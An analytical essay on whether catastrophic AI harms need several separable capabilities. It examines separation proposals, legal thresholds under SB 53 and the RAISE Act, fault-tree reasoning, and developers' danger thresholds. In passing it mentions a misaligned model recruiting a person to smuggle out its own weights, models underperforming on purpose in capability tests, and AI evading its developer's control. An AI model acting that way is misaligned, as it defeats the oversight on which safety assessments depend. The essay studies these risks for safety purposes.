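# Do catastrophic AI harms require several separable capabilities at once?

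## The case for splitting dangerous capabilities between AI systems

Architectural separation is an approach to AI safety in which developers divide capabilities that are dangerous in combination between different AI systems, or put them under different permissions, so that no one system has them all. For example, a system with expert knowledge of biology might have no way of acting in the world, while one that can act freely might know only a single trade. The approach depends on the claim that a catastrophe requires several capabilities at once, so withholding one of them is enough to prevent it.

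If that claim is true, developers could keep making systems that surpass people in particular fields and get much of their safety from dividing the work between systems, without first solving the harder problem of giving a single powerful system the right goals. If it is false, dividing the work would make the systems less useful and provide little protection. Meanwhile, the industry has been moving towards combining capabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading companies as increasingly focused on generalist agents, which plan and act by themselves across almost all the tasks that people can perform.

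### Pathways, capabilities and uplift

A harm pathway is a sequence of steps that leads from an intention or a fault to a harm. In a fraud, for instance, the steps are roughly finding a victim, winning the victim's trust, and collecting the money. A pathway can also begin without ill will. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), describes a hypothetical AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line by overloading it, unaware that the line needs maintenance.

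A capability is something that a person, group or AI system can reliably do, such as write working software or culture cells. A system that succeeds one time in fifty lacks the capability in this sense, although it may achieve much the same result if it can easily try fifty times. The same capability can be used in several steps, and one step can require two capabilities.

Uplift is how much better someone does with AI than with the other means available to them. It depends on the person as much as on the system. For example, a model that explains a textbook well gives a beginner a lot of uplift but gives the textbook's author none.

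A developer can separate capabilities by trying to build a model that lacks a skill, or by denying a model the access it would need to use that skill. For example, a model might never learn how to culture cells, or it might know the subject well but have no connection to a laboratory. Further training can restore a missing skill, and access restrictions fail if the software or the people enforcing them fail.

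### The argument in three premises

Put as strongly as possible, the argument runs as follows.

1. Every pathway to a catastrophic harm needs several capabilities together.
2. Developers can build AI systems that have some of these capabilities without the others.
3. Nobody can rejoin the separated capabilities, or get the missing one elsewhere.

Therefore, keeping the capabilities in separate AI systems prevents catastrophe.

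This reconstruction is stronger than what the best-known advocates of separation say themselves, but it is useful because it shows where the argument might fail. A single exception to "every" or "nobody" leaves a route open.

How much premise 1 claims depends on whose capabilities one counts. Almost any large undertaking, harmful or not, takes several capabilities, so if the premise counts all of them, it is nearly always true and not very informative. The premise is more useful if it counts only the capabilities people need *from AI*. If a criminal group already has staff, money and a way of collecting payments, and lacks only one capability, an AI that supplies it completes the pathway, however narrow the AI is. Separation can protect people from such a group only if the group needs several capabilities from AI. Harms for which the people responsible need only one are single-capability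 harms, and they are counterexamples to the premise on this reading. They could also be classified under premise 3, since the group got everything else elsewhere, and the choice matters little as long as they are counted.

The claim that every catastrophic AI harm requires several capabilities at once would be false if there were one clear case, recorded or credibly modelled, of a harm above the threshold that needed only a single capability from an AI. A weaker claim about most pathways, or about the worst ones, could still be true.

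Training and testing could provide evidence against separability. Models might learn a dangerous capability along with useful ones that nobody wants to give up, or recover it after developers have removed it. Shah and colleagues write that removing dangerous capabilities from a model has "so far remained elusive technically", and that it may sacrifice too many beneficial uses. Developers could still separate capabilities by limiting what each system is permitted to access, because this does not require the model to lack the capability. Evidence that systems get past those limits would count against this approach.

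The premise that nobody can rejoin the separated capabilities fails if people can get the missing one from a second AI system, from published work or by hiring someone. It also fails if an AI system can fill the gap itself. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned system (one that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent) recruiting a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In that case, the AI gets what it lacks from a human. This is probably the hardest premise to defend, because a developer controls its own products but has little say over what other people sell, publish or agree to do.

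### Four versions of the idea

In computer security, the idea goes back at least to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial that lists eight design principles. One of them is separation of privilege. A mechanism that takes two keys to open is more robust than one that takes a single key, because the designer can put different people, programs or organisations in charge of each key. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to get at the information. Saltzer and Schroeder credit R. Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applies to computers, and they cite as examples bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people both give the correct command. Another principle, least privilege, gives every program and user only the access that the job requires, which limits the damage from a mistake.

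These principles separate permissions, not skills. In that literature, a "capability" is an unforgeable ticket proving that its holder may use something. The analogy with AI is therefore imperfect in a way that affects the whole argument. A safe-deposit box takes two keys because somebody built it that way. Nobody designed the pathways to a catastrophe, so people have to find out how many separate skills each one requires and whether any of them can be bypassed.

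Saltzer and Schroeder made modest claims for their principles, which they thought "serve best as warnings". They also discuss the work factor, which compares the effort needed to get around a mechanism with the attacker's resources. A barrier that is adequate against a person at a terminal can be minor against someone with a large computer. That suggests a weaker case for separation, in which splitting capabilities makes a harm harder to cause without ruling it out, and the added difficulty shrinks as attackers get better tools.

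*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divides AI by task into "comprehensive AI services", many systems that each perform tasks for people, including developing new services. The report offers this model as an alternative to the common picture of superintelligence as a single agent that pursues goals and improves itself. In the model, general intelligence belongs to the whole collection, and agents are one kind of product among others. The report mainly separates the ability to improve AI from the agency of any one system. AI can improve rapidly through a distributed research process that people guide, so the improvement need not happen inside one opaque agent.

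Drexler argues that a developer can limit a system's task without limiting what it knows about the world. His proposal therefore depends less on removing knowledge from models than one might expect, and more on keeping the systems separate. He argues that collusion between systems is fragile and easy to disrupt, but he also grants that AI services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to develop.

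In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre argues that this combination makes humans so effective, and that a machine that had it at or above the level of top experts could replace people wholesale and would escape their control. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he considers systems with only one of the three properties the least worrying, such as an auction-bidding bot (autonomy), a small language model (generality) or the Go-playing program AlphaGo (intelligence). Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and Aguirre would prevent the development of systems with all three at full strength.

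In that chapter, Aguirre expects developers to combine limited parts into composite systems that are both highly general and highly capable. This deliberately rejoins separated properties, and its safety depends on people being able to monitor and control the whole system. Aguirre also acknowledges that AI tools without full autonomy could give someone with ill intent the kind of expertise that once required finding, paying and persuading a team of specialists. Keeping the three properties apart does not address that danger, for which Aguirre proposes managed access and strict limits on public release.

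Bengio and colleagues propose separating understanding from agency, the ability to change the world in pursuit of goals. Their "Scientist AI" has two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that gives probabilistic answers to questions. It may come to understand the world far better than people do, but its developers would train it to explain and never to pursue a goal. They want to avoid agency because many goals, including harmless-looking ones, give an agent reasons to preserve itself and gather power, and superhuman skill at persuasion, deception or programming would make such an agent dangerous. To prevent agency from emerging, the training objective would not depend on interaction with the real world. Bengio and colleagues also list breadth of knowledge, scope of action and the ability to plan over long periods as things a developer could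 take away from an AI.

One intended use of a Scientist AI is as a guardrail for an agent. It would estimate the chance that the agent's proposed action will do harm and block the action if the risk is too high. Understanding and agency would then be used together again, with understanding as a check on agency, which is closer to the bank's two keys than to simple isolation.

Drexler, Aguirre and Bengio's group are mainly concerned with AI that acts on its own. The argument looks most plausible there, because a system without goals has no reason to seek capabilities it lacks. When a person uses a non-agentic system, however, the person supplies the agency. Cyberattacks, biological weapons and fraud usually involve human intent, so they are a harder test of the argument than the cases these proposals mainly address. Failing that test would not by itself refute the proposals.

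### How much harm counts as a catastrophe

Testing premise 1 requires a threshold for catastrophic harm, and two American states have written one into law. California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than one billion dollars in property damage or loss (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In this argument, catastrophic harm means harm above either the casualty or the property threshold.

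The statute adds a condition about conduct. The incident must involve a model doing at least one of these things:

- helping someone, at the level of an expert, to make or release a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

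New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same definition, though older summaries give another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), from December 2025, defines a "critical harm" as 100 or more deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The replacement bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has "more than fifty people" and the same billion dollars from a single incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls the two definitions identical. Neither law counts a fall in share value as damage.

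Some of this wording conflicts with the case for separation. A model only has to contribute materially, so it can fall within the definition by supplying one capability, even if other people or systems supply the rest. Both laws also roughly test for uplift by excluding risks from information that the public can already find in substantially similar form. However, that information must be available from a source "other than a foundation model", so the exclusion doesn't apply merely because a rival's AI would have given the same answer.

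The number of capabilities a pathway needs also depends on how much harm counts as catastrophic. In *Catastrophic AI misuse*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours argues that even the most damaging cyberattack would not come close to causing extinction, and that any existential danger from one would most likely come through something else, such as access to nuclear or biological weapons. A cyberattack is therefore one of several steps if the threshold is extinction, but it can be enough on its own if the threshold is a billion dollars in damage.

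The words "single incident" matter just as much. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes an earlier draft of SB 53 that covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The enacted text kept only "single incident". Neither state's act defines the term, so it is unclear whether one group's campaign against fifty thousand people counts as one incident or fifty thousand.

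*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites losses of 16.6 billion dollars from 859,532 complaints to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024. That total is more than sixteen times the legal threshold of one billion dollars, but the average loss per complaint is about 19,300 dollars, so it would take some 52,000 average complaints to reach the threshold. Reported losses are a lower bound. The same paper uses an estimate of about 500 billion dollars a year for cybercrime worldwide, with a 90 percent interval from 100 billion to one trillion, though that figure includes spending on defence, which the statutes would not obviously count as damage.

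Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected yearly harm from a pathway by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. A single-incident rule counts only the harm from each success. If small harms are added up instead, more attempts can push the total past the threshold for catastrophe, even if no attempt becomes more sophisticated. An AI that only made one familiar step easier could then contribute to a catastrophe, and premise 1 would be much harder to defend. The single-incident rule therefore favours the argument, because it excludes the harms most likely to need only one capability from an AI.

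## What it means for capabilities to be jointly necessary

Premise 1 of the argument for separation is that every pathway to a catastrophic harm needs several capabilities together. Whether withholding any one of them would prevent the harm depends on what "needs" means, because a capability can be necessary for one pathway and irrelevant to another that leads to the same harm.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

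A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it, and sufficient if the outcome always follows from it. Oxygen is necessary for a house fire but not sufficient, since a house can contain oxygen without burning. Capabilities are jointly necessary for a pathway to harm if the pathway fails when any one of them is missing.

Many things people call causes are neither necessary nor sufficient for their effects. J. L. Mackie's 1965 article *Causes and Conditions* discusses a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The house could have burned without it, for instance if someone had knocked over a lighted stove. The short circuit was also not enough by itself, and burned down the house only because there was flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. Together these conditions were sufficient, but the others would not have started a fire without the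 short circuit. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

A minimal sufficient set for a harm pathway is a set of capabilities that completes the pathway but would no longer do so if any member were removed. Its members are jointly necessary for that pathway, but other sets without them may lead to the same harm. Mackie's fire also depended on the absence of a sprinkler. Similarly, whether a set of capabilities is sufficient depends on the state of the defences, so a set that is sufficient today may not be once defenders improve.

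Suppose a harm results from capabilities A and B together, or from C and D together. Premise 1 is true because every pathway needs two capabilities, but no single capability is necessary for the harm. A developer who withholds A leaves the pathway through C and D open. Premise 1 therefore implies that each pathway can be blocked by removing some capability, but not that removing any one capability would block them all.

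### AND gates and OR gates

Engineers draw structures like these as fault trees, which Bell Laboratories developed in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. The failure is at the top of the tree, and its possible causes branch out below, joined by gates. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur to produce the event above, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. For example, a hospital ward loses power if the mains supply fails AND the backup generator fails, and the generator fails if it has no fuel OR its starter is broken. The minimal sufficient sets, which engineers call minimal cut sets, are {mains failure, no fuel} and {mains failure, broken starter}.

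In his 1999 article *Attack Trees*, the security expert Bruce Schneier applied the same idea to deliberate attacks, putting the attacker's goal at the top in place of the failure. A thief can open a safe by forcing it OR by learning the combination. Eavesdropping on the owner to learn the combination works only if the thief can listen in AND the owner says it aloud. Schneier also attached costs to the branches. An AND gate costs the attacker the sum of its branches, while an OR gate costs only as much as its cheapest branch. If a defender makes the cheapest branch of an OR gate more expensive, the attacker's cost can rise no higher than that of the next cheapest branch.

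Real pathways mix the two. In the cyberattack model of Anterola and colleagues, an AND gate joins the phases that an attack requires, but the first phase, gaining access, has an OR gate of its own because attackers have more than one way in. (The model also gives each phase a probability, which matters a great deal for how much protection an AND gate provides.)

A fault tree is only useful if its branches are complete. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, contrast AI with power infrastructure, where engineers can diagram the generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates. They argue that neural networks are hard to divide into parts this way, and that an AI system can find paths to failure that nobody has drawn. If an analyst leaves one capability out of a jointly necessary set, the harm looks easier to cause than it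 is. Missing an entire set is worse, because the harm then looks harder to cause than it is, and a developer who relies on keeping capabilities separate may feel safe for no good reason.

### An example with letters

Suppose a harm follows from capabilities A, B and C together, or from A and D together. Its minimal sufficient sets are {A, B, C} and {A, D}. A is necessary for the harm because it belongs to both sets. B, C and D are each necessary only within one set.

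To be sure of preventing the harm, a defender has to remove at least one member of each set. Removing A does this, and so does removing D along with either B or C. Removing B and C but not D leaves {A, D} intact.

Suppose a developer builds two systems. System X has A and B, and system Y has C and D. Neither has a complete set, so each looks safe when examined alone. The table shows the result for people who start with different capabilities.

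| The user already has | Can cause the harm with X (A, B) | Can cause the harm with Y (C, D) | Can cause the harm with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | Yes |
| A | No | Yes, through {A, D} | Yes |
| B | No | No | Yes |
| C | Yes, through {A, B, C} | No | Yes |
| D | Yes, through {A, D} | No | Yes |

Separation fails for someone who already has A, because Y supplies D, and for someone who has C or D, because X supplies the rest. It works only for people who start with B or with nothing and cannot use both systems. Anyone who can use both gets all four capabilities from them.

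The last column assumes that combining the work of two systems takes no skill. If it does take skill, that skill is another capability and belongs in any set that depends on it. A user who cannot combine the results then cannot cause the harm, unless one of the systems can combine them.

The developer could divide the capabilities better by putting A alone in one system and B, C and D in the other. A user who starts with C could then no longer complete a set with either system. But no arrangement protects against users who start with A or D, because the set {A, D} has only two members. A user who has one needs only the other, and can get it from whichever system has it.

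### The general condition

Let U be the capabilities that a user already has, O the ones that the user can get from outside (for example, from published work, other people or another company's AI), and S the ones that a particular AI system supplies. Separation works against that user only if no system completes a minimal sufficient set once U and O are counted. If M stands for a minimal sufficient set, the condition is:

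M ⊄ U ∪ O ∪ S, for every M and every S.

In words, no set of capabilities may be fully covered by what the user has, what the user can get elsewhere and what one system provides, combined. The developer controls only S, what the system provides.

A set's gap consists of its members that are in neither U nor O. If the gap is empty, the user can cause the harm without the developer's AI, and nothing the developer does to its systems will prevent it. If the gap has one member, any system with that capability completes the set, so the developer can withhold the capability from all its systems, but separating capabilities across systems doesn't help. The single-capability harms of premise 1 are these cases. Separating capabilities can help only when the gap has at least two members and no one system has all of them. So if every capability exists in some system, separation protects only against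 people who lack at least two members of every set.

If a user can reach several systems, S has to include everything those systems supply. Dividing capabilities among the systems then doesn't stop the user, who fails only if some needed capability is missing from all of them. Saltzer and Schroeder's two keys have the same weakness, since the second key adds no protection if one person carries both. Separation between AI systems therefore also requires a developer to control which combinations of systems each person can use, and to recognise when two accounts belong to the same person.

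The condition also applies to an AI that acts on its own. U is then empty or consists of whatever the system has already gained, and O includes anything it can get from other systems or from people it persuades to help.

### The problem of description

All of this takes a list of capabilities as given, but people have to decide how finely to divide the list. Posting a letter can be described as one act or as three: walking to the postbox, lifting the letter and letting go of it. Someone can make a pathway look difficult by dividing it into dozens of steps, or easy by describing it as one.

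Published accounts of biological weapons differ in how many parts they divide the process into. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines the capabilities the company considers dangerous, describes tests that cover five stages of creating a biological threat. Anthropic's equivalent document, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a threshold that mentions four kinds of work but treats them as a single end-to-end accomplishment. Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses a hazard, an event and a consequence, where the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities. AI therefore contributes one thing to the pathway in Chin's description, while the same AI could contribute to five stages in OpenAI's. All three descriptions are reasonable for their different purposes, but none shows how many capabilities the harm requires.

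The example with letters shows why counting capabilities fails. Suppose an analyst splits D into ten smaller capabilities. The set {A, D} now has eleven members, which makes the harm look more difficult, but if Y supplies all ten together, someone who has A can cause the harm as easily as before. Suppose instead that the analyst merges B and C into one capability, E. The sets become {A, E} and {A, D}, and a user who has only C seems to have nothing useful, even though X supplies the other half of E and completes the set. Separation fails against this user, but the merged sets hide that.

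Steps are also different from capabilities. Anterola and colleagues mention a 32-step test of AI agents on a simulated corporate network. An agent might use the same few skills in every step, and if so, the number of steps is not evidence that a developer could divide the task between systems.

Dividing a task into several capabilities is informative if the division corresponds to some difference in the world. One such difference is that people can fail at one step after succeeding at another. Another is that different people or tools supply the steps. It is useful to divide writing a persuasive letter in Portuguese into persuasion and knowledge of Portuguese, because some persuasive people speak no Portuguese and translators could help them. Dividing it into writing the first half and writing the second half is not useful, since nobody offers one without the other. A third difference is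 that a defender can block one step without blocking the other, as a bank does when it stops a payment without knowing anything about the letter that prompted it.

A division can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, people may fail at one step but not the other, even though any AI model that learns one also learns the other. The division then describes human attackers well but doesn't help with designing AI systems. For separation, the most important test is whether an AI system can have one capability without the other (premise 2).

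In April 2025, OpenAI split the "Model Autonomy" category of its earlier framework into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation. OpenAI says it treats self-improvement separately partly because it poses a distinct risk and the company measures it with different tests. That is a better reason for the split than the number of categories it produces, but being able to measure two capabilities separately does not mean that a developer can build one without the other.

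### Developers' own danger thresholds

AI companies' safety policies set capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The policies are a useful test of these definitions, because a company has to decide whether one capability is enough to make a model dangerous or several are needed together.

OpenAI's framework has two levels of cybersecurity capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. The framework lists two ways to do this, either of which is enough: automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. It introduces them with "including", so there may be others. A model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws across many well-protected critical systems without human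 intervention, or plan and carry out novel attacks given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI evidently does not think both conditions at either level are necessary for danger. This doesn't show that either one is sufficient for a catastrophe, because the thresholds only mark capabilities that could meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Each condition also requires several capabilities at once. Automating a whole operation, for example, takes many skills, which the policy groups under one name. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is far above the threshold in SB 53. A capability that falls short of OpenAI's threshold might therefore still be enough for a catastrophe under that law.

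OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirms that Astra is the first model to meet that threshold. The company describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", so a developer can designate a model as Critical even if it currently lacks that access. Withholding access can count only as a safeguard and does not bring the model back below the threshold.

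These conditions may soon change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI still applied the 2025 version's "either" condition to Astra.

Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by outcome. In the September 2025 version that Anterola and colleagues quote, a model reaches the threshold if it gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". This definition does not specify how many capabilities a model needs. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Applying Google DeepMind's threshold means estimating who would use the model, what they already have and how well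 their targets are defended, which are the same facts the general condition requires.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds cover known chemical or biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. According to Anterola and colleagues, the May 2025 policy said that AI able to enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyberattacks could pose serious risks, but left the exact threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026. The missing threshold is weak evidence about how dangerous Anthropic thinks cyberattacks are, because the company reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and handles the definition in SB 53 separately.

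Several of the biological thresholds specify who the user is, and so fix U. OpenAI's High level assumes a novice with a basic technical background, and one of the two conditions for its Critical level assumes an expert. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, revised in May (Anthropic, 2026), assumes a team with millions of dollars and well-trained scientists. A model reaches the threshold if it can substitute for the scarce expertise that Anthropic considers the main barrier today, so that the team doesn't need to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. In terms of the example, the team has every member of the set except one. If Anthropic is right, dividing capabilities between systems would help only if the developer could split up that expertise itself and keep the team from using all the parts.

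The clearest examples of jointly necessary capabilities are in the thresholds for AI that acts against its developers' wishes. Anthropic describes systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous operation and subterfuge. Without that access, a system with the same skills would fall below the threshold. OpenAI similarly warns that a model able to get past its technical safeguards could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's control over all other risks. As these companies word their thresholds, capabilities are jointly necessary mostly when the intent comes from the AI, while one capability, or any one of several, is usually enough when it comes from a person.

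### From a missing capability to safety

Developers sometimes reason that a model is safe because it lacks a capability that some harm requires. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models' "own limitations" had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracks. This reasoning is valid if the harm does require the capability and the model does lack it, but most of the difficulty is in establishing those two things.

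A capability can be necessary for one pathway only. In the example, a model's lack of B does not prevent the harm if someone can use D instead. A developer has to show that the model lacks either a capability common to all the sets, like A, or at least one capability from each set. Both approaches require a complete list of sets. Even then, the model's lack of a capability may not be enough, because the user may be able to supply it. System Y lacks A, which is necessary for the harm, but it still completes {A, D} for a person who can supply A. The capability has to be missing from everything available to the user, and testing the model alone cannot establish that.

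The argument is therefore stronger for an AI acting alone than for one that helps a person. OpenAI's framework lists claims that could show a misaligned model to be safe. They include "Lack of Autonomous Capability" (the model cannot carry out tasks by itself) and a system architecture that denies the model the permissions or output channels it would need. The corresponding list for malicious users has no such claims and relies instead on refusals, monitoring and restricting access to trusted people. A person who directs a model supplies the autonomy, so the model's lack of it offers little protection.

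Showing that a model lacks a capability is also harder than showing that it has one. One convincing success is good evidence that a model can do something, but a failed test may only mean that the testers did not find the right approach. OpenAI tries to reduce this problem by testing versions of its models that rarely refuse and by using the best available software for drawing out their abilities, but it still regards any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A model might also perform badly on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the risk from misaligned models is limited, in part because they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes.

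The absence of a capability also does not last. OpenAI requires a new assessment when a change could make the old one inapplicable, such as letting customers train a model further or releasing its weights. Newer models can also gain the capability that a safety argument assumed was missing. OpenAI deployed its first model with High cyber capability in February 2026, ten months after writing about its models' limitations, and designated Astra as Critical seven months later. Anthropic's policy allows an early safety argument about misaligned AI to "rely heavily on capability limitations", but Anthropic expects developers to add restrictions, monitoring and evidence about the model's behaviour as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

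## Multiplying the chances of each step

This report has so far treated each capability as something a person or system either has or lacks. In practice, attackers often attempt steps that succeed only some of the time, and a developer who withholds help with a step usually makes success less likely but still possible. How much protection this gives depends on how much a lower chance of completing one step reduces the chance of the whole harm.

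### The product rule

When every step of a pathway has to succeed, the chance of completing it is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the chance of completing the first step, and each later factor is the chance of completing that step once all the earlier ones have succeeded. The formula is exact when the factors are defined this way, but multiplying the unconditional chances can give an answer that is far off. Suppose a burglar has a 0.5 chance of getting through a gate and a 0.5 chance of getting through the door behind it. Multiplying the two gives 0.25. But if one key opens both, a burglar who gets through the gate will also get through the door, so the true chance is 0.5. If opening the gate sets off an alarm that makes the door harder to get through, the true chance is below 0.25.

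The table shows the result for a pathway of five steps, where each figure already takes success at the earlier steps into account.

| Chance at each step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|
| 0.6 at every step | 0.078 |
| 0.9 at one step, 0.6 at the other four | 0.117 |
| 0.9 at every step | 0.59 |
| 0.06 at one step, 0.6 at the other four | 0.0078 |

Help at one step makes this attacker 1.5 times as likely to succeed, but the attack still fails about 88 times in 100. Help at all five steps makes success about 7.6 times as likely, because the factor of 1.5 applies five times. A narrow AI system that helps with one step is therefore much less useful to the attacker than a general one that helps throughout. This difference is probably the best quantitative argument for keeping capabilities apart. The last row shows that a safeguard that cuts the chance of success at any one step to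 a tenth of its previous value cuts the chance of the whole attack by the same factor.

### The O-ring model

The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on the same formula in a 1993 article, *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The name refers to the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although the shuttle had thousands of other parts. In Kremer's model, making a product takes a series of tasks, and a worker's skill is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task. Output is proportional to these shares multiplied together, so a firm cannot replace one skilled worker with two careless ones. A skilled worker is also worth more to a firm whose other workers are skilled, so skilled workers tend to end up in the same firms.

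The same is true of help with a harm. Raising one step from 0.6 to 0.9 adds about 0.04 to the chance of success if the attacker is at 0.6 on the other four, but about 0.20 if the attacker is at 0.9 on them. If a group is at 0.9 on four steps and 0.01 on the fifth, an AI that raises the fifth to 0.9 makes the group ninety times as likely to succeed. Help at one step therefore adds little for attackers who are mediocre at everything, but it can add a lot for a professional team with one weak point.

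Under the formula, a pathway can also never be more likely to succeed than its hardest step. If AI cannot improve a step that succeeds one time in a hundred, helping with the other steps cannot raise the pathway's chance of success above one in a hundred.

### Shared skill, repeated attempts and alternative routes

An average chance of 0.6 per step can combine attackers of very different skill. Suppose half of all attackers have a 0.9 chance of completing each step and the other half have a 0.3 chance. The skilled half then have a 0.59 chance of completing all five steps, and the unskilled half have a 0.002 chance. The average is about 0.30, nearly four times the 0.078 that comes from raising 0.6 to the fifth power.

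The product rule still holds here, but 0.6 is the right figure only for the first step. Three quarters of the people who complete that step are skilled, so the average chance at the second is 0.75. At the remaining steps it is about 0.84, 0.88 and 0.89, because fewer unskilled people are left each time. These five figures multiply to 0.30. An experimenter who tested each step on a fresh group of volunteers would find 0.6 every time and miss this rise, so a trial needs to count how many participants complete all the steps. The same problem arises if an AI model that is good at one step tends to be good at the others, or if an analyst is unsure how hard the steps are. Someone who thinks the steps are equally likely to be all easy (0.9) or all hard (0.3) should also put the chance of completing all five at 0.30.

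Attackers can also try again. Twenty independent attempts with a chance of 0.078 each produce at least one success about 80 percent of the time. That figure depends on the attempts being independent. If one attacker drawn at random from the mixed group above tries twenty times, a skilled one is almost certain to succeed and an unskilled one has a chance of about 5 percent, for an average of 52 percent. If twenty different attackers from that group try once each, the chance of at least one success is 99.9 percent. Repetition matters most where attempts require few resources and a failure doesn't alert anyone. Under the single-incident rule in SB 53, repetition makes a catastrophe more likely only if one success can do enough damage.

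Alternative routes also raise the chance of success, by an amount that depends on whether they replace the whole pathway or single steps. When an attacker can try two independent options with chances a and b, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). With two complete five-step routes, each with a 0.078 chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 0.15. If there is one route but each step has two options with a 0.6 chance each, each step has a 0.84 chance of success and the whole route has a 0.42 chance. But an attacker may not be able to try both options. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) adds a CHOICE gate for cases where taking one option rules out the other, for example because a failed attempt would expose the attacker.

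### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave him a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6 percent. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. At 50 percent each, his chance of passing the last two would have been 25 percent, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

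Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI risk, made this the main example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone splits an event into stages, gives each a probability, multiplies them and gets a very small number. Yudkowsky thinks this goes wrong in three ways. First, people use the probability each stage had at the outset, when they should assume that every earlier stage has already happened. Even those who know this tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one. Second, they overlook other ways of reaching the same result. Third, they avoid extreme probabilities, so they can push the answer as low as they like by listing enough stages, which tempts a motivated sceptic to list more.

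The first two errors are the problems of shared skill and alternative routes described earlier. The third comes from how people choose the probabilities, and it gets worse as the number of stages grows. For example, if someone assigns a cautious-looking 0.8 to each of ten stages, the product is about 0.11.

Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman, who had used this method to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing a body in the hope of reviving it later) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016) that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps, that he had looked for alternative routes and found them much less likely, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He conceded that it is hard to fully imagine the earlier steps having succeeded, and that his first version had too many categories for "other" failures. But he defended the method, saying that businesses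 routinely estimate the share of people who will move from each stage of a process to the next and multiply the shares, and that this works much better than guessing the total. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post quoted a participant in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time.

Kaufman's business example works partly because a company can count the people who reached each stage, so it can measure the conditional shares directly. Nobody has such counts for catastrophes, so forecasters have to estimate the conditional probabilities themselves. A later post, *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), claims that the method gives systematically low answers even when people try to do this. Still, the replies establish that multiplying stages isn't a fallacy in itself, so a critic of a low estimate has to say which factor is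 too low or which route is missing.

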